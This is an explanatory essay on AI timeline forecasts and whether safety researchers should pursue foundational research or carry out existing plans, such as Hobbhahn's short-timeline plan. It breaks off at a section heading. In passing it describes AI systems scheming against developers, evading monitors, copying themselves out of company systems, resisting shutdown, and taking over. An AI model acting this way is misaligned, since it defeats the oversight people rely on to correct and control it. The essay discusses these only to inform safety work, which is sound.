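# How AI timelines affect the choice between foundational safety research and existing plans

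## What AI timelines are and what choice they bear on

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Researchers have to choose their projects without knowing how long they have before AI transforms the world. A researcher planning her next three years could improve techniques that an AI company could use now, or she could work on a problem that nobody knows how to solve. If AI transforms the world in two years, her work on the unsolved problem will probably have produced nothing usable by then. If it takes twenty years, the techniques she improved may belong to systems that no longer exist, while the other problem may still be unsolved. Safety researchers disagree about how much the expected date should affect her choice.

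### Two kinds of work

An existing plan is a set of safety measures a company could carry out with techniques that are known or nearly ready. For example, a company might let an AI agent write its software while a weaker but more trusted model checks each of the agent's actions and passes suspicious ones to a human reviewer. The parts of this scheme exist, but the company would still need to do the engineering and measure how often the monitor misses sabotage, how many false alarms the reviewers can handle, and whether a more capable agent could evade the monitor.

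Foundational research looks for the concepts or theory that people would need to understand and align advanced AI (to align a system is to make its goals match what its designers intend). It has no immediate application. A main example is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and rational decisions are. One problem it studies is that an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. If the designers reward shutdown, they may give the agent a reason to get itself switched off. Researchers have no agreed general theory of an agent that competently pursues a goal and still lets people stop it or change the goal.

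The two kinds of work differ in how long they take, once started, to have a first useful effect. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists foundational research, along with founding a field, writing a book and completing a PhD, as work that can "pay off handsomely, but only after a number of years". By contrast, better monitoring might be in use within months.

### What the forecasts are about

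A person's AI timelines are a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. Forecasters choose different levels, and the choice matters a great deal. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from the valley. As the mist thickens around them, they cannot agree on when they entered the cloud. He notes that an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current systems already count as AGI. He would require more capability, but he thinks the point is debatable.

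For planning, Ord prefers the term transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. His examples include AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned. He chooses this threshold because plans that mature after AI reaches it are likely to be badly disrupted.

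Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers charity, describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. Their median forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better or more cheaply than humans. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, but when asked about occupations instead, the same researchers gave only a 20% chance that machines could automate all of them by 2079.

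In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several other dates that people mean by "timelines", including when AI has taken over AI research, when an AI takeover is visible, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is arguably the deadline for a researcher choosing a project, since her results have to be in use before then. However, most published estimates are about AI capabilities.

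### Why a forecast is a distribution

Ord's essay reports the timelines of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. That widely read scenario, published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research. Kokotajlo was forecasting when an AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of March 2026, he thought 2028 was the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would arrive by the end of that year. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

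These figures describe one curve, whose peak is the mode, the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 50% chance, and the 80% interval runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%. AI forecasts are heavily skewed, because arrival cannot happen before today but could be many decades away. The long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode, whereas the two coincide in a symmetrical bell curve. So Kokotajlo could name 2028 as the most likely year and still think the odds were nearly three to one against arrival by the end of it.

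Much confusion comes from losing this distinction. Ord says that by the time *AI 2027* was being written, Kokotajlo regarded 2027 as an early, illustrative date and no longer as his median. Many media outlets still reported it as a precise prediction. Two people with the same probability distribution can also seem to disagree when one stresses that the world might change within a few years and the other that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

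Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. His threshold is an AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is eight years from Kokotajlo's, but the two aren't directly comparable because their thresholds differ. Kokotajlo's concerns what a system can do, while Ord's includes an effect on the world, which could lag behind the ability.

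Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of expert-level AI by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A researcher who began a three-year project in March 2026 would finish shortly after the current term. On those numbers, there is a little under a one in three chance that expert-level AI arrives before she finishes, and about a one in four chance that it arrives more than a decade after she starts. Both chances are too large to ignore, even though Kokotajlo is a leading exponent of short timelines.

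### Forecasts in late 2026

Kokotajlo's estimates have since changed considerably. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revise their forecasts every few months. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, he brought forward his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The August update changed little, but in it the group made explicit that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

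The large revision came in November, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

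On 10 November they therefore published much earlier dates. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo had given essentially the same threshold a 27% chance before 2029.

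Most of the group's calculations put the Superhuman AI Researcher somewhere between early 2027 and mid-2028, but their agreement is limited support for these dates because the methods share much of their evidence, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures on how much work its AI does. Some also rest on employees' reports of their own productivity, which may be too high. Outsiders cannot check the central input either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues say they published in haste and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

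Mowshowitz wrote on 18 November that the new dates go somewhat too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030.

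Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. About 1,900 people have answered Barnett's *Date of Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first general AI system will arrive. In a 2026 reading, the median date was November 2030, with a displayed range from March 2028 to October 2036. About a year earlier, the estimate had been October 2033. As 80,000 Hours points out, the site's definition is awkward for judging when AI could do research. It requires skill with robots, which many research tasks do not need, and doesn't cover long projects or new scientific insight.

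The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which draws on a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers who answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before METR's report. They forecast whether and when a majority of the panel would agree that a commercially available system could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it happened by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting political and economic events, said 2047. When the 20% chance of no AGI this century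 is included, the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance is later than 2050, though probably before 2065.

Recent forecasting errors give some reason to discount the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts were closer but still too slow. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Writing in October 2026, Todd says that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September, though formal validation could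 take several years. But most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Since the panel's definition of AGI is based on paid work across the whole economy, forecasters' errors about mathematics do not show that 2050 is wrong by a similar margin.

### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, describes how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed along with the forecasts. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, "short timelines" meant roughly 10 to 20 years, and people who held them argued that preparation should start right away because it could take that long. "Long timelines" meant no sign of AGI within 30 years, if it came this century at all, so people who held them considered work on controlling it premature. Now "short" means within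 about five years, and many defenders of "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Ord's example of a long view is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

Older arguments about what to do if timelines are short may refer to a span that now counts as long. Someone writing in 2018, for example, may have meant a span with ample time for a doctorate and several years of research after it.

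How much a gap between two timelines matters also depends on how far away the event is. In the discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader observed that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians were no closer together even though the dates were getting nearer. Lifland replied that an extra year makes more difference to what people should do when the event is half a year away than when it is ten years away. He added that, at the extreme, an event one day away and an event ten days away would call for much the same actions.

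### Date, takeoff speed and type of system

Forecasters estimate the date of human-level AI separately from the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Metaculus users put the time from a weak form of AGI to the first superintelligent AI at 28 months, with a range from about 8 months to nearly ten years. In August the AI Futures Project revised its model to include the time companies need to train new models before they can benefit from better software. This revision, which had little to do with when takeoff would begin, made a very fast takeoff less likely in the model. The length of takeoff matters for safety work because it affects how long researchers would have to study human-level systems and use them as assistants. They would have years if such AI arrived in 2028 and takeoff was slow, but almost no time if it arrived in 2035 and takeoff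 lasted a few weeks.

What kind of system arrives first is a separate question. It might excel at AI research and little else, or it might be an all-round expert. It might descend from today's large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, or work on principles that nobody has yet discovered. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design those models use. An arrival in 2035 would leave time for another change as large. A safety technique that relies on reading a model's written reasoning would be of little use for a system that did not reason in words. An early arrival makes a descendant of current systems more likely, but some researchers think the type of system should count for more than the date when choosing what to study.

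Researchers draw four main conclusions about what to work on. Some hold that when little time remains, people should carry out the best plans they already have. Others reply that timelines seldom change which research is best, because certain technical problems need solving no matter when AI arrives. Defenders of foundational research argue that its steps must be done in order and take years, which extra money and staff cannot shorten. Ord and others would divide effort between work suited to an early arrival and work suited to a late one, so that some of it is useful in either case.

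## The case for carrying out existing plans when time is short

The case for existing plans starts from the possibility that AGI is only a few years away. If it is, research that first becomes useful after AGI arrives will come too late to make the arrival safer. People already know how to build some measures that would lower the risk, but companies have not finished putting them in place. On this view, safety researchers should spend their time getting those measures ready. The conclusion depends on each of these steps, and its most thorough defenders have doubts about several of them.

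### Hobbhahn's plan

Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he imagines an AI company asking him for advice. The company expects to build AGI by 2027 and will carry out whatever safety plan he gives it, as long as the plan causes no more than three months' delay. Hobbhahn wanted to have the best possible answer ready, but he thought nobody had a good one. A few people had posted checklists, and companies had published frameworks with some commitments, but he found them too vague given the stakes. He asked the companies to publish their detailed plans, leaving out any secrets, so that outsiders could criticise and improve them.

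His median forecast was that in 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability. By 2028, companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. He thinks readers should give such a timeline at least a 10% chance, which is enough to make a plan for it worth having even if they don't share his median.

Hobbhahn makes pessimistic assumptions about everything outside his plan: safety research produces no breakthroughs, governments pass no major laws and sign no treaties, and nobody is willing to stop racing. The plan has two minimum requirements. The company must prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the system) and prevent the model from copying itself out of the company's systems. Also, the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully, meaning secretly working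 against its developers without their being able to detect or stop it. The plan aims to safely reach the point where both conditions hold, because the company can then use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of human safety research in under a year.

He sorts the measures into two layers. Layer 1 contains what he considers indispensable:

- keeping the written reasoning of AI systems readable and accurate
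- monitoring that reasoning and the systems' actions
- limiting the damage a scheming system could do
- finding out when and why models scheme
- testing whether these precautions work
- strong physical and computer security

He would accept up to twice the running cost for readable reasoning in ordinary uses, and up to five times in high-stakes ones. Layer 2 includes better alignment training, more openness about safety plans, and a safety culture so strict that he thinks only militaries might have one today. It also includes continued research on how models work inside and on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

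Hobbhahn wants that research to go on, but he calls working out the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet" if time is short. He does not include agent foundations in either layer. One commenter suggested that people in that field usually have no plan for short timelines because they assume everyone dies in that case. Hobbhahn does say short timelines might favour conceptual work in one way, because researchers could write a hundred project proposals now and leave AI systems to carry them out later. He says he has not thought this through.

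### Jurkovic's advice for a three-year timeline

A few weeks earlier, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024), Nikola Jurkovic had asked what individuals should do if AGI was three years away. He defined AGI as an AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, and his median estimate for its arrival was the end of 2027. The post draws on workshops he had run with about 50 participants.

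Jurkovic listed several things humanity needed in order to survive but did not yet have. AI companies had no sensible plan for handing research over to AI agents and had made no commitments on how much computing power those agents would spend on safety. Their security could not keep out a hostile state. Governments had no way to manage the tensions that AGI would cause between nuclear powers. He put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at about 15%. He also expected the US government to take control of the companies, and worried that it would do so too late, without a plan, or in a way that drove out safety experts.

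Jurkovic expects few people to have any influence, so he tells researchers to join one of the few organisations that will affect the outcome, or to become someone whom its leaders would call for advice. He suggests that researchers outside the AI companies multiply a project's importance by the probability that a company will use the result. A rough test is whether the company's staff would share it on their internal chat. He also advises people to skip preparatory steps where they can, for example by applying to an AI company now instead of first spending a year gaining credentials elsewhere. He recommends planning year by year and counting only what has to happen before AGI, because "AGI can do the rest". He accepts that some projects are bets on long timelines, but thinks they deserve much less weight than they would if AGI were 20 years away.

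### How the dated predictions turned out

Jurkovic predicted slightly faster AI progress for 2025 than occurred. He expected AI to score about 85% by the end of June on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. According to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the best score in August was 75%.

He also expected AI assistants to do most two-hour software tasks competently by the end of 2025. METR's main measure of this ability is the time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Late that year, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about five hours. A model with a five-hour horizon should succeed on more than half of two-hour tasks, so the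 prediction held on this measure. But "competently" suggests a higher standard than succeeding half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would have been just under an hour.

Jurkovic correctly predicted that by the end of 2026, AI agents would be competently doing coding tasks that take people several days. By July, the best models were often completing tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, according to Rob Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), to which Jurkovic contributed. Hamza Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that, by these measurements, leading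 models can finish tasks about a working week long, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

The same measurements show why success on long tasks is weak evidence that AI can replace researchers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do best where a computer can check the answer, since developers can then train them on huge numbers of automatically graded attempts. Wiblin adds that the people whose times METR uses are new to the software they work on, while a company's own engineers might be up to ten times faster on some tasks. Models are also too unreliable to replace those engineers on tasks at their 50% horizon. By a METR rule of thumb that Wiblin cites, a model always completes about a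 third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

Jurkovic's political predictions were less accurate. He expected company employees to be alarmed by the end of 2026, and more than 1,350 of them have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. But he thought the US government would lock down the companies late in the year, almost nationalising them. Instead, Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn.

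In February 2026, Jurkovic moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029. He said his numbers for 2025 had been a little too high, and the abilities AI gained had changed the pace of research and adoption less than he expected. He stood by his recommendations. Other forecasters of short timelines were early too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in its scenario, and by August it had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt examines this forecast sceptically in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Models that cannot design a useful test for METR do not fit Anthropic's description well.

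Errors of this size only slightly weaken the argument for existing plans. At 65% of the expected pace, three years of progress would take a little over four and a half years, which is still too short for a research programme that needs ten. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is also most of the way back to Hobbhahn and Jurkovic's dates. That forecast easily meets Hobbhahn's 10% threshold, as do Kokotajlo's much more cautious figures from March.

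### Whether slower research comes too late

That AGI might arrive before a project pays off does not by itself make the project a bad choice. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a probability *p* that AGI will arrive before her foundational project is usable. If that happens, the project achieves nothing, whereas practical work would have done an amount of good *E*. If AGI arrives later, suppose the project does more good than practical work would have, by an amount *D*. The project is then the better choice when

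(1 − *p*) × *D* > *p* × *E*.

*D* has to be more than about 0.43 times *E* if *p* is 30%, and more than about 2.3 times *E* if *p* is 70%. So the shorter the timelines, the larger the advantage foundational work must have in the cases where it arrives in time. Someone who thinks practical measures achieve little even when AGI comes early (a small *E*) could still choose the foundational project when *p* is 70%.

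In a 2022 comment on alignment researcher John Wentworth's essay *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, Jacob Cannell gives a historical reason to expect theorists to be too late. He argues that people contribute to a new technology roughly in order of abstraction. Scientists explore the principles early, while research engineers make the last contributions and get most of the reward. He says that others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were experimenting with flying machines, and that by then a theorist could no longer affect the outcome.

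Cannell infers that if AGI is less than ten years away, nearly all the important early theory already exists, including Bayesian statistics, optimisation and the relevant neuroscience. It would then be unwise to start a research career that produces nothing for five years. If AGI is less than five years away, he suggests quickly becoming a research engineer or getting to know the people who will matter.

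With the steam engine, the engineering came before the theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a far more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first general theory of what limits an engine's efficiency until 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Even the Wrights had some basic research left to do. They found that the published figures for lift were wrong and built a wind tunnel in 1901 to measure their own.

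Modern AI resembles the steam engine in that engineers have built systems whose abilities no theory adequately explains. Cannell's list also consists of ideas for making AI work, and the theory behind a technology's power can be complete when the theory needed to make it safe has barely begun. But the history of the steam engine offers little reassurance to safety theorists who are short of time. Carnot's work appeared 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and in the meantime engineers could learn from burst boilers. If the first AGI could take over, a theory that arrives after it may be useless. Cannell's practical advice could therefore still be sound even if his account of history is too neat.

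### Whether making the known measures ready is the best use of effort

Hobbhahn describes his plan as throwing "the kitchen sink at the problem", with almost no theoretical grounding. He compares it to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has considered seatbelts or airbags. He has no strong evidence that the measures would fail independently, and if one kind of deception defeated several of them at once, combining them would add little. He also points out an inconsistency, which is that a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might equally refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning.

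Replies to Hobbhahn's post raise further problems. Monitoring helps only if a company stops using a model it has caught scheming, and a company in a race might keep using it. One commenter argued that Hobbhahn's minimum standard of security would not stop the most capable states from stealing a model if they made the theft a top priority. Another asked what happens after the plan succeeds. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after o1 came out, so a company with the first safe AGI might have only about nine weeks before someone else built an unsafe one.

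These objections show that the measures depend on decisions by company leaders and governments. A safety researcher cannot bring about those decisions by improving a monitor. The measures may still be useful, and how well they work in tests is a separate question.

Even if the measures help, human researchers may not be the ones who should build them. A further reply pointed out that AI will speed up some safety work far more than other work. Projects that need mainly labour could gain much more than those that need mainly computing power. AI agents have improved fastest at checkable tasks such as coding a monitor, so a year of human engineering now might save only a few weeks of AI labour later. METR's experience with AI-designed tests suggests that agents are less able to decide what a safety test should measure. For someone persuaded by Hobbhahn, this is a reason to concentrate on the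 parts of Layer 1 that need judgement, and to build early whatever must be in place before companies can rely on the agents, such as security.

### Plans that involve governments

In the first reply to Hobbhahn's post, a commenter named Akash thought it reasonable to assume that governments will not react in time, but objected that this leaves out all the work that could make the US government more likely to act, or to act well. A short-timeline plan centred on government would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and briefings for senior policymakers by people who had rehearsed the likely counterarguments. It would prepare officials to detect and respond to emergencies. It would also specify what the trailing companies should do if one company pulled far ahead, and include designs for a national or international AI project and for ways to verify an agreement.

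Akash said nobody can be confident in the obvious objection, that a government is unlikely to do much in two or three years, because governments sometimes change course abruptly. The US passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and few people foresaw how much attention ChatGPT would draw from officials. Hobbhahn welcomed the suggestion and asked for someone to write such a plan.

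The AI Futures Project published a very detailed plan in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the plan, the US and China agree to regulate AI jointly, without having to trust each other. They control the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies may keep building more capable systems, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and AIs of that level work on alignment under heavy guard. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

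Such an agreement, if it held, would remove the shortage of time that the case for existing plans depends on. Foundational research also has a place in the plan's best outcome, in which researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI that they can prove is aligned.

The agreement would be hard to get. Alexander says that the technology for monitoring data centres is still one or two years away. A reader of the plan objected that it requires political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides a full draft treaty but concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. A researcher who expects AGI in 2027 or 2028 would have to start work on verification immediately, and would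 probably still want Hobbhahn's measures in case the diplomacy failed.

### Acting on a plan without trusting it

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, someone who had worked on it for months said they had seen better plans, but none of those was written up in such detail. Hobbhahn thought his own suggestions were nowhere near sufficient. These people don't contradict themselves when they recommend acting on plans they don't trust.

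A plan can be worth carrying out even if it can't be trusted to bring risk down to an acceptable level, as long as it is better than the available alternatives. Suppose that a set of measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 30%. A researcher who can do nothing more useful should help put them in place. But a company deciding whether to build the system could also decline to build it, and a 30% chance of catastrophe is a very strong reason to decline. The fact that the measures are worth putting in place doesn't show that the remaining risk is low enough for the company to go ahead.

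Hobbhahn made a similar distinction when a commenter challenged his claim that any plan without all of Layer 1 would very likely end in catastrophe. The commenter argued that a company might well get through safely with only readable reasoning and good monitoring. Hobbhahn agreed and said he meant that leaving anything out would exceed the risk humanity should accept, a threshold he put far below certain disaster.

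If a plan is the best one available, carrying it out is better than doing nothing, but that does not settle whether a researcher should spend the next year carrying it out or looking for a better one. Alexander defends Plan A partly with an argument he takes from the economist Milton Friedman, that whoever has a plausible plan ready in a crisis will shape the future. That is a reason to have a plan ready by the time the crisis comes. But if a company needs only a year or so to put a plan into effect, researchers who expect AGI in five years still have time to search for a better one.

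## The case that timelines seldom change which research is best

In August 2022, John Wentworth proposed a rule for when researchers must stop looking for a better safety plan and carry one out. He estimated that engineers would need about 18 months to implement the best alignment idea available, run basic tests and deploy it. If takeoff is further away than that, researchers still have time to find a better idea, and he thinks they should spend it mainly on foundational understanding. By this rule, people who expect AGI in ten years should be doing much the same work today as people who expect it in a hundred.

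### The 18-month and five-year thresholds

Wentworth thought the job would probably take less than six months, but he estimated 18 to allow for the tendency to underestimate how long projects take. When a reader asked why he chose 18, he said that a fairly complicated software project takes roughly that long, and that a competent team that takes longer has usually run into an unsolved research problem. So he would probably say that a safety idea needing three years of engineering still needed research. His estimate does not include the time it might take to persuade a company's leaders to pay for the measure.

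The rule can still hold if the assumed deployment time changes. A commenter called sudo asked Wentworth what he would think if deployment took five years. Wentworth replied that he would then care about the chance of takeoff within about five years. He would care a little whether AGI was 10 or 100 years away, and still hardly at all whether it was 30 or 100. He also accepted that the threshold gets shorter if AI takes over part of the engineering.

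He favours large investments in recruiting and mentoring new researchers if AGI is more than about five years away. A brilliant young person may need three to five years of study before making important progress, whereas an experienced person can contribute now but may have little room to improve. He grants that the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years may matter a great deal to humanity's chances of survival, but he doesn't think it changes many decisions.

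Zach Stein-Perlman warned that readers would stretch this into a claim that timelines hardly matter for anything, although people in AI policy find them useful for setting priorities. Another commenter pointed to very expensive policy options, such as buying up AI chips or the companies that make them. Wentworth thought even these depended on timelines only if timelines were shorter than about five years. He expected chipmakers to respond by raising prices within months and production within about two years, and new companies to enter the market within about five.

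### Subproblems that many approaches share

The 18-month rule does not show that researchers should spend their spare time on foundations. With five years left, they could spend all five improving monitors. Wentworth gave his reason for preferring foundations in *The Plan* (2021). He thinks people are so confused about agents and alignment that they cannot tell whether a change to a safety technique has brought them closer to the goal. Similarly, engineers could keep improving the range of gliders without getting any nearer to the moon. He therefore expects even partly resolving the confusion to be worth far more than anything else researchers could achieve with the same effort.

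The commenter sudo doubted that partial progress would help much. Sudo argued that some projects, such as defining what an agent is, would bring a large benefit but only after years of work, while others, such as better ways to confine an AI, might gain a few weeks. Which kind is worth developing therefore depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. In sudo's comparison with self-driving cars, a team that needs an impressive demonstration soon will rely on detailed maps, special road markings and hand-written rules for awkward cases, while a team that wants a car to drive anywhere will train a general system.

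Wentworth agreed that this was where they differed. He expects the foundational progress that matters to come from subproblems that hinder many different approaches. Solving part of such a subproblem should help several approaches soon, including modest ones. If work on defining agency addresses no shared subproblem, he doubts it is on the right path. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he illustrates this with someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, before anyone knew which design would work. In that position, Wentworth would have worked on building prototypes quickly from unusual materials and on seeing the electric fields and charges inside them, because those abilities would have been useful for almost any design.

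His main candidate for a shared subproblem in alignment is abstraction, meaning how a mind summarises a complicated world in a manageable number of concepts. The 2025 update to *The Plan* explains the idea with gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so the details soon become almost useless for prediction. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have reason to describe the gas by those three quantities. If the same is true of trees and people, an AI may have concepts that correspond to ours, and researchers could learn to find them. He thinks people need to understand abstraction to read a neural network's internal concepts reliably and to develop a theory of agents, which has to define, for example, when one thing is a copy of another.

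The rule depends heavily on this claim about partial progress. Suppose a research programme takes ten years and is useless until it is complete. It may be well worth starting if AGI is 20 years away but not if AGI is five years away, so the date matters even when AGI is much more than 18 months away. A researcher can safely ignore the difference only if the research produces useful results along the way.

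Wentworth's own record gives limited support for expecting early practical results. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which engineers would apply them to reading neural networks. The 2024 update to *The Plan* describes three to four months that he and his collaborator David Lorell spent on an image editor that would have let users change a picture by editing the abstractions inside an image-generating network. It did not work very well, and they came to see the project as a major mistake because it had taught them so little. Several weeks spent applying the theory to fluid mechanics had also produced nothing notable.

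They have produced mathematical results that Wentworth says go far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the whole effort has between one and ten full-time researchers. The lack of a working tool after four years counts against the expectation that partial progress soon helps more practical work, but given these results and the small number of researchers, it doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

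### What an early date reveals about the kind of AI

Daniel Paleka, replying to Wentworth, objected that timelines matter for research because they are closely tied to the kind of AI that arrives. If AGI is less than 10 years away, the first dangerous systems are more likely to resemble today's than if it is 10 to 30 years away. A method for reading the internals of a transformer might fail completely on another design. Of the findings in Anthropic's 2022 papers on reading these internals, Paleka thought only superposition had a chance of carrying over. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

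Wentworth agreed that the kind of AI matters a lot when choosing research, but called it a separate question from when that AI will arrive. He thought most forecasters would do more useful work by asking directly what properties the first AI to take off will have.

Adam Jermyn replied that the date helps to answer that question, because longer timelines leave room for people to invent new designs. Wentworth said that the date of takeoff depends on which design takes off first, not the other way around. He was willing to accept a narrower argument, that how long current designs would need to reach takeoff helps determine whether another design overtakes them. Jermyn endorsed that argument and a broader one. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips tomorrow, his timelines would get much longer for a reason unrelated to AI design, and he would then expect a more efficient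 design that nobody has yet invented to arrive first.

Jermyn's example shows that the date AGI arrives can affect its design. But a researcher choosing a project doesn't need to know which causes the other. A falling barometer is a good reason to take a coat even though it doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, if a forecast she trusts puts AGI two years away, she should become more confident that it will descend from current models, and may reasonably choose to study those models. Wentworth's reply is better as advice to forecasters, who could investigate the design directly.

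His own choice of research is partly a response to the same uncertainty. In the discussion of the 2024 update, he said he worried that findings about today's networks would lose their relevance even without a new design as big as the transformer. A large reasoning model might in effect simulate a whole society of people talking to each other, and its words would then relate to its effects on the world very differently than an older chatbot's do. A theory that applied to any network would be valuable in that case, but it would have less of an advantage over specialised work if researchers could be confident that the first dangerous AI would closely resemble an existing model.

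### A small chance of a very early arrival

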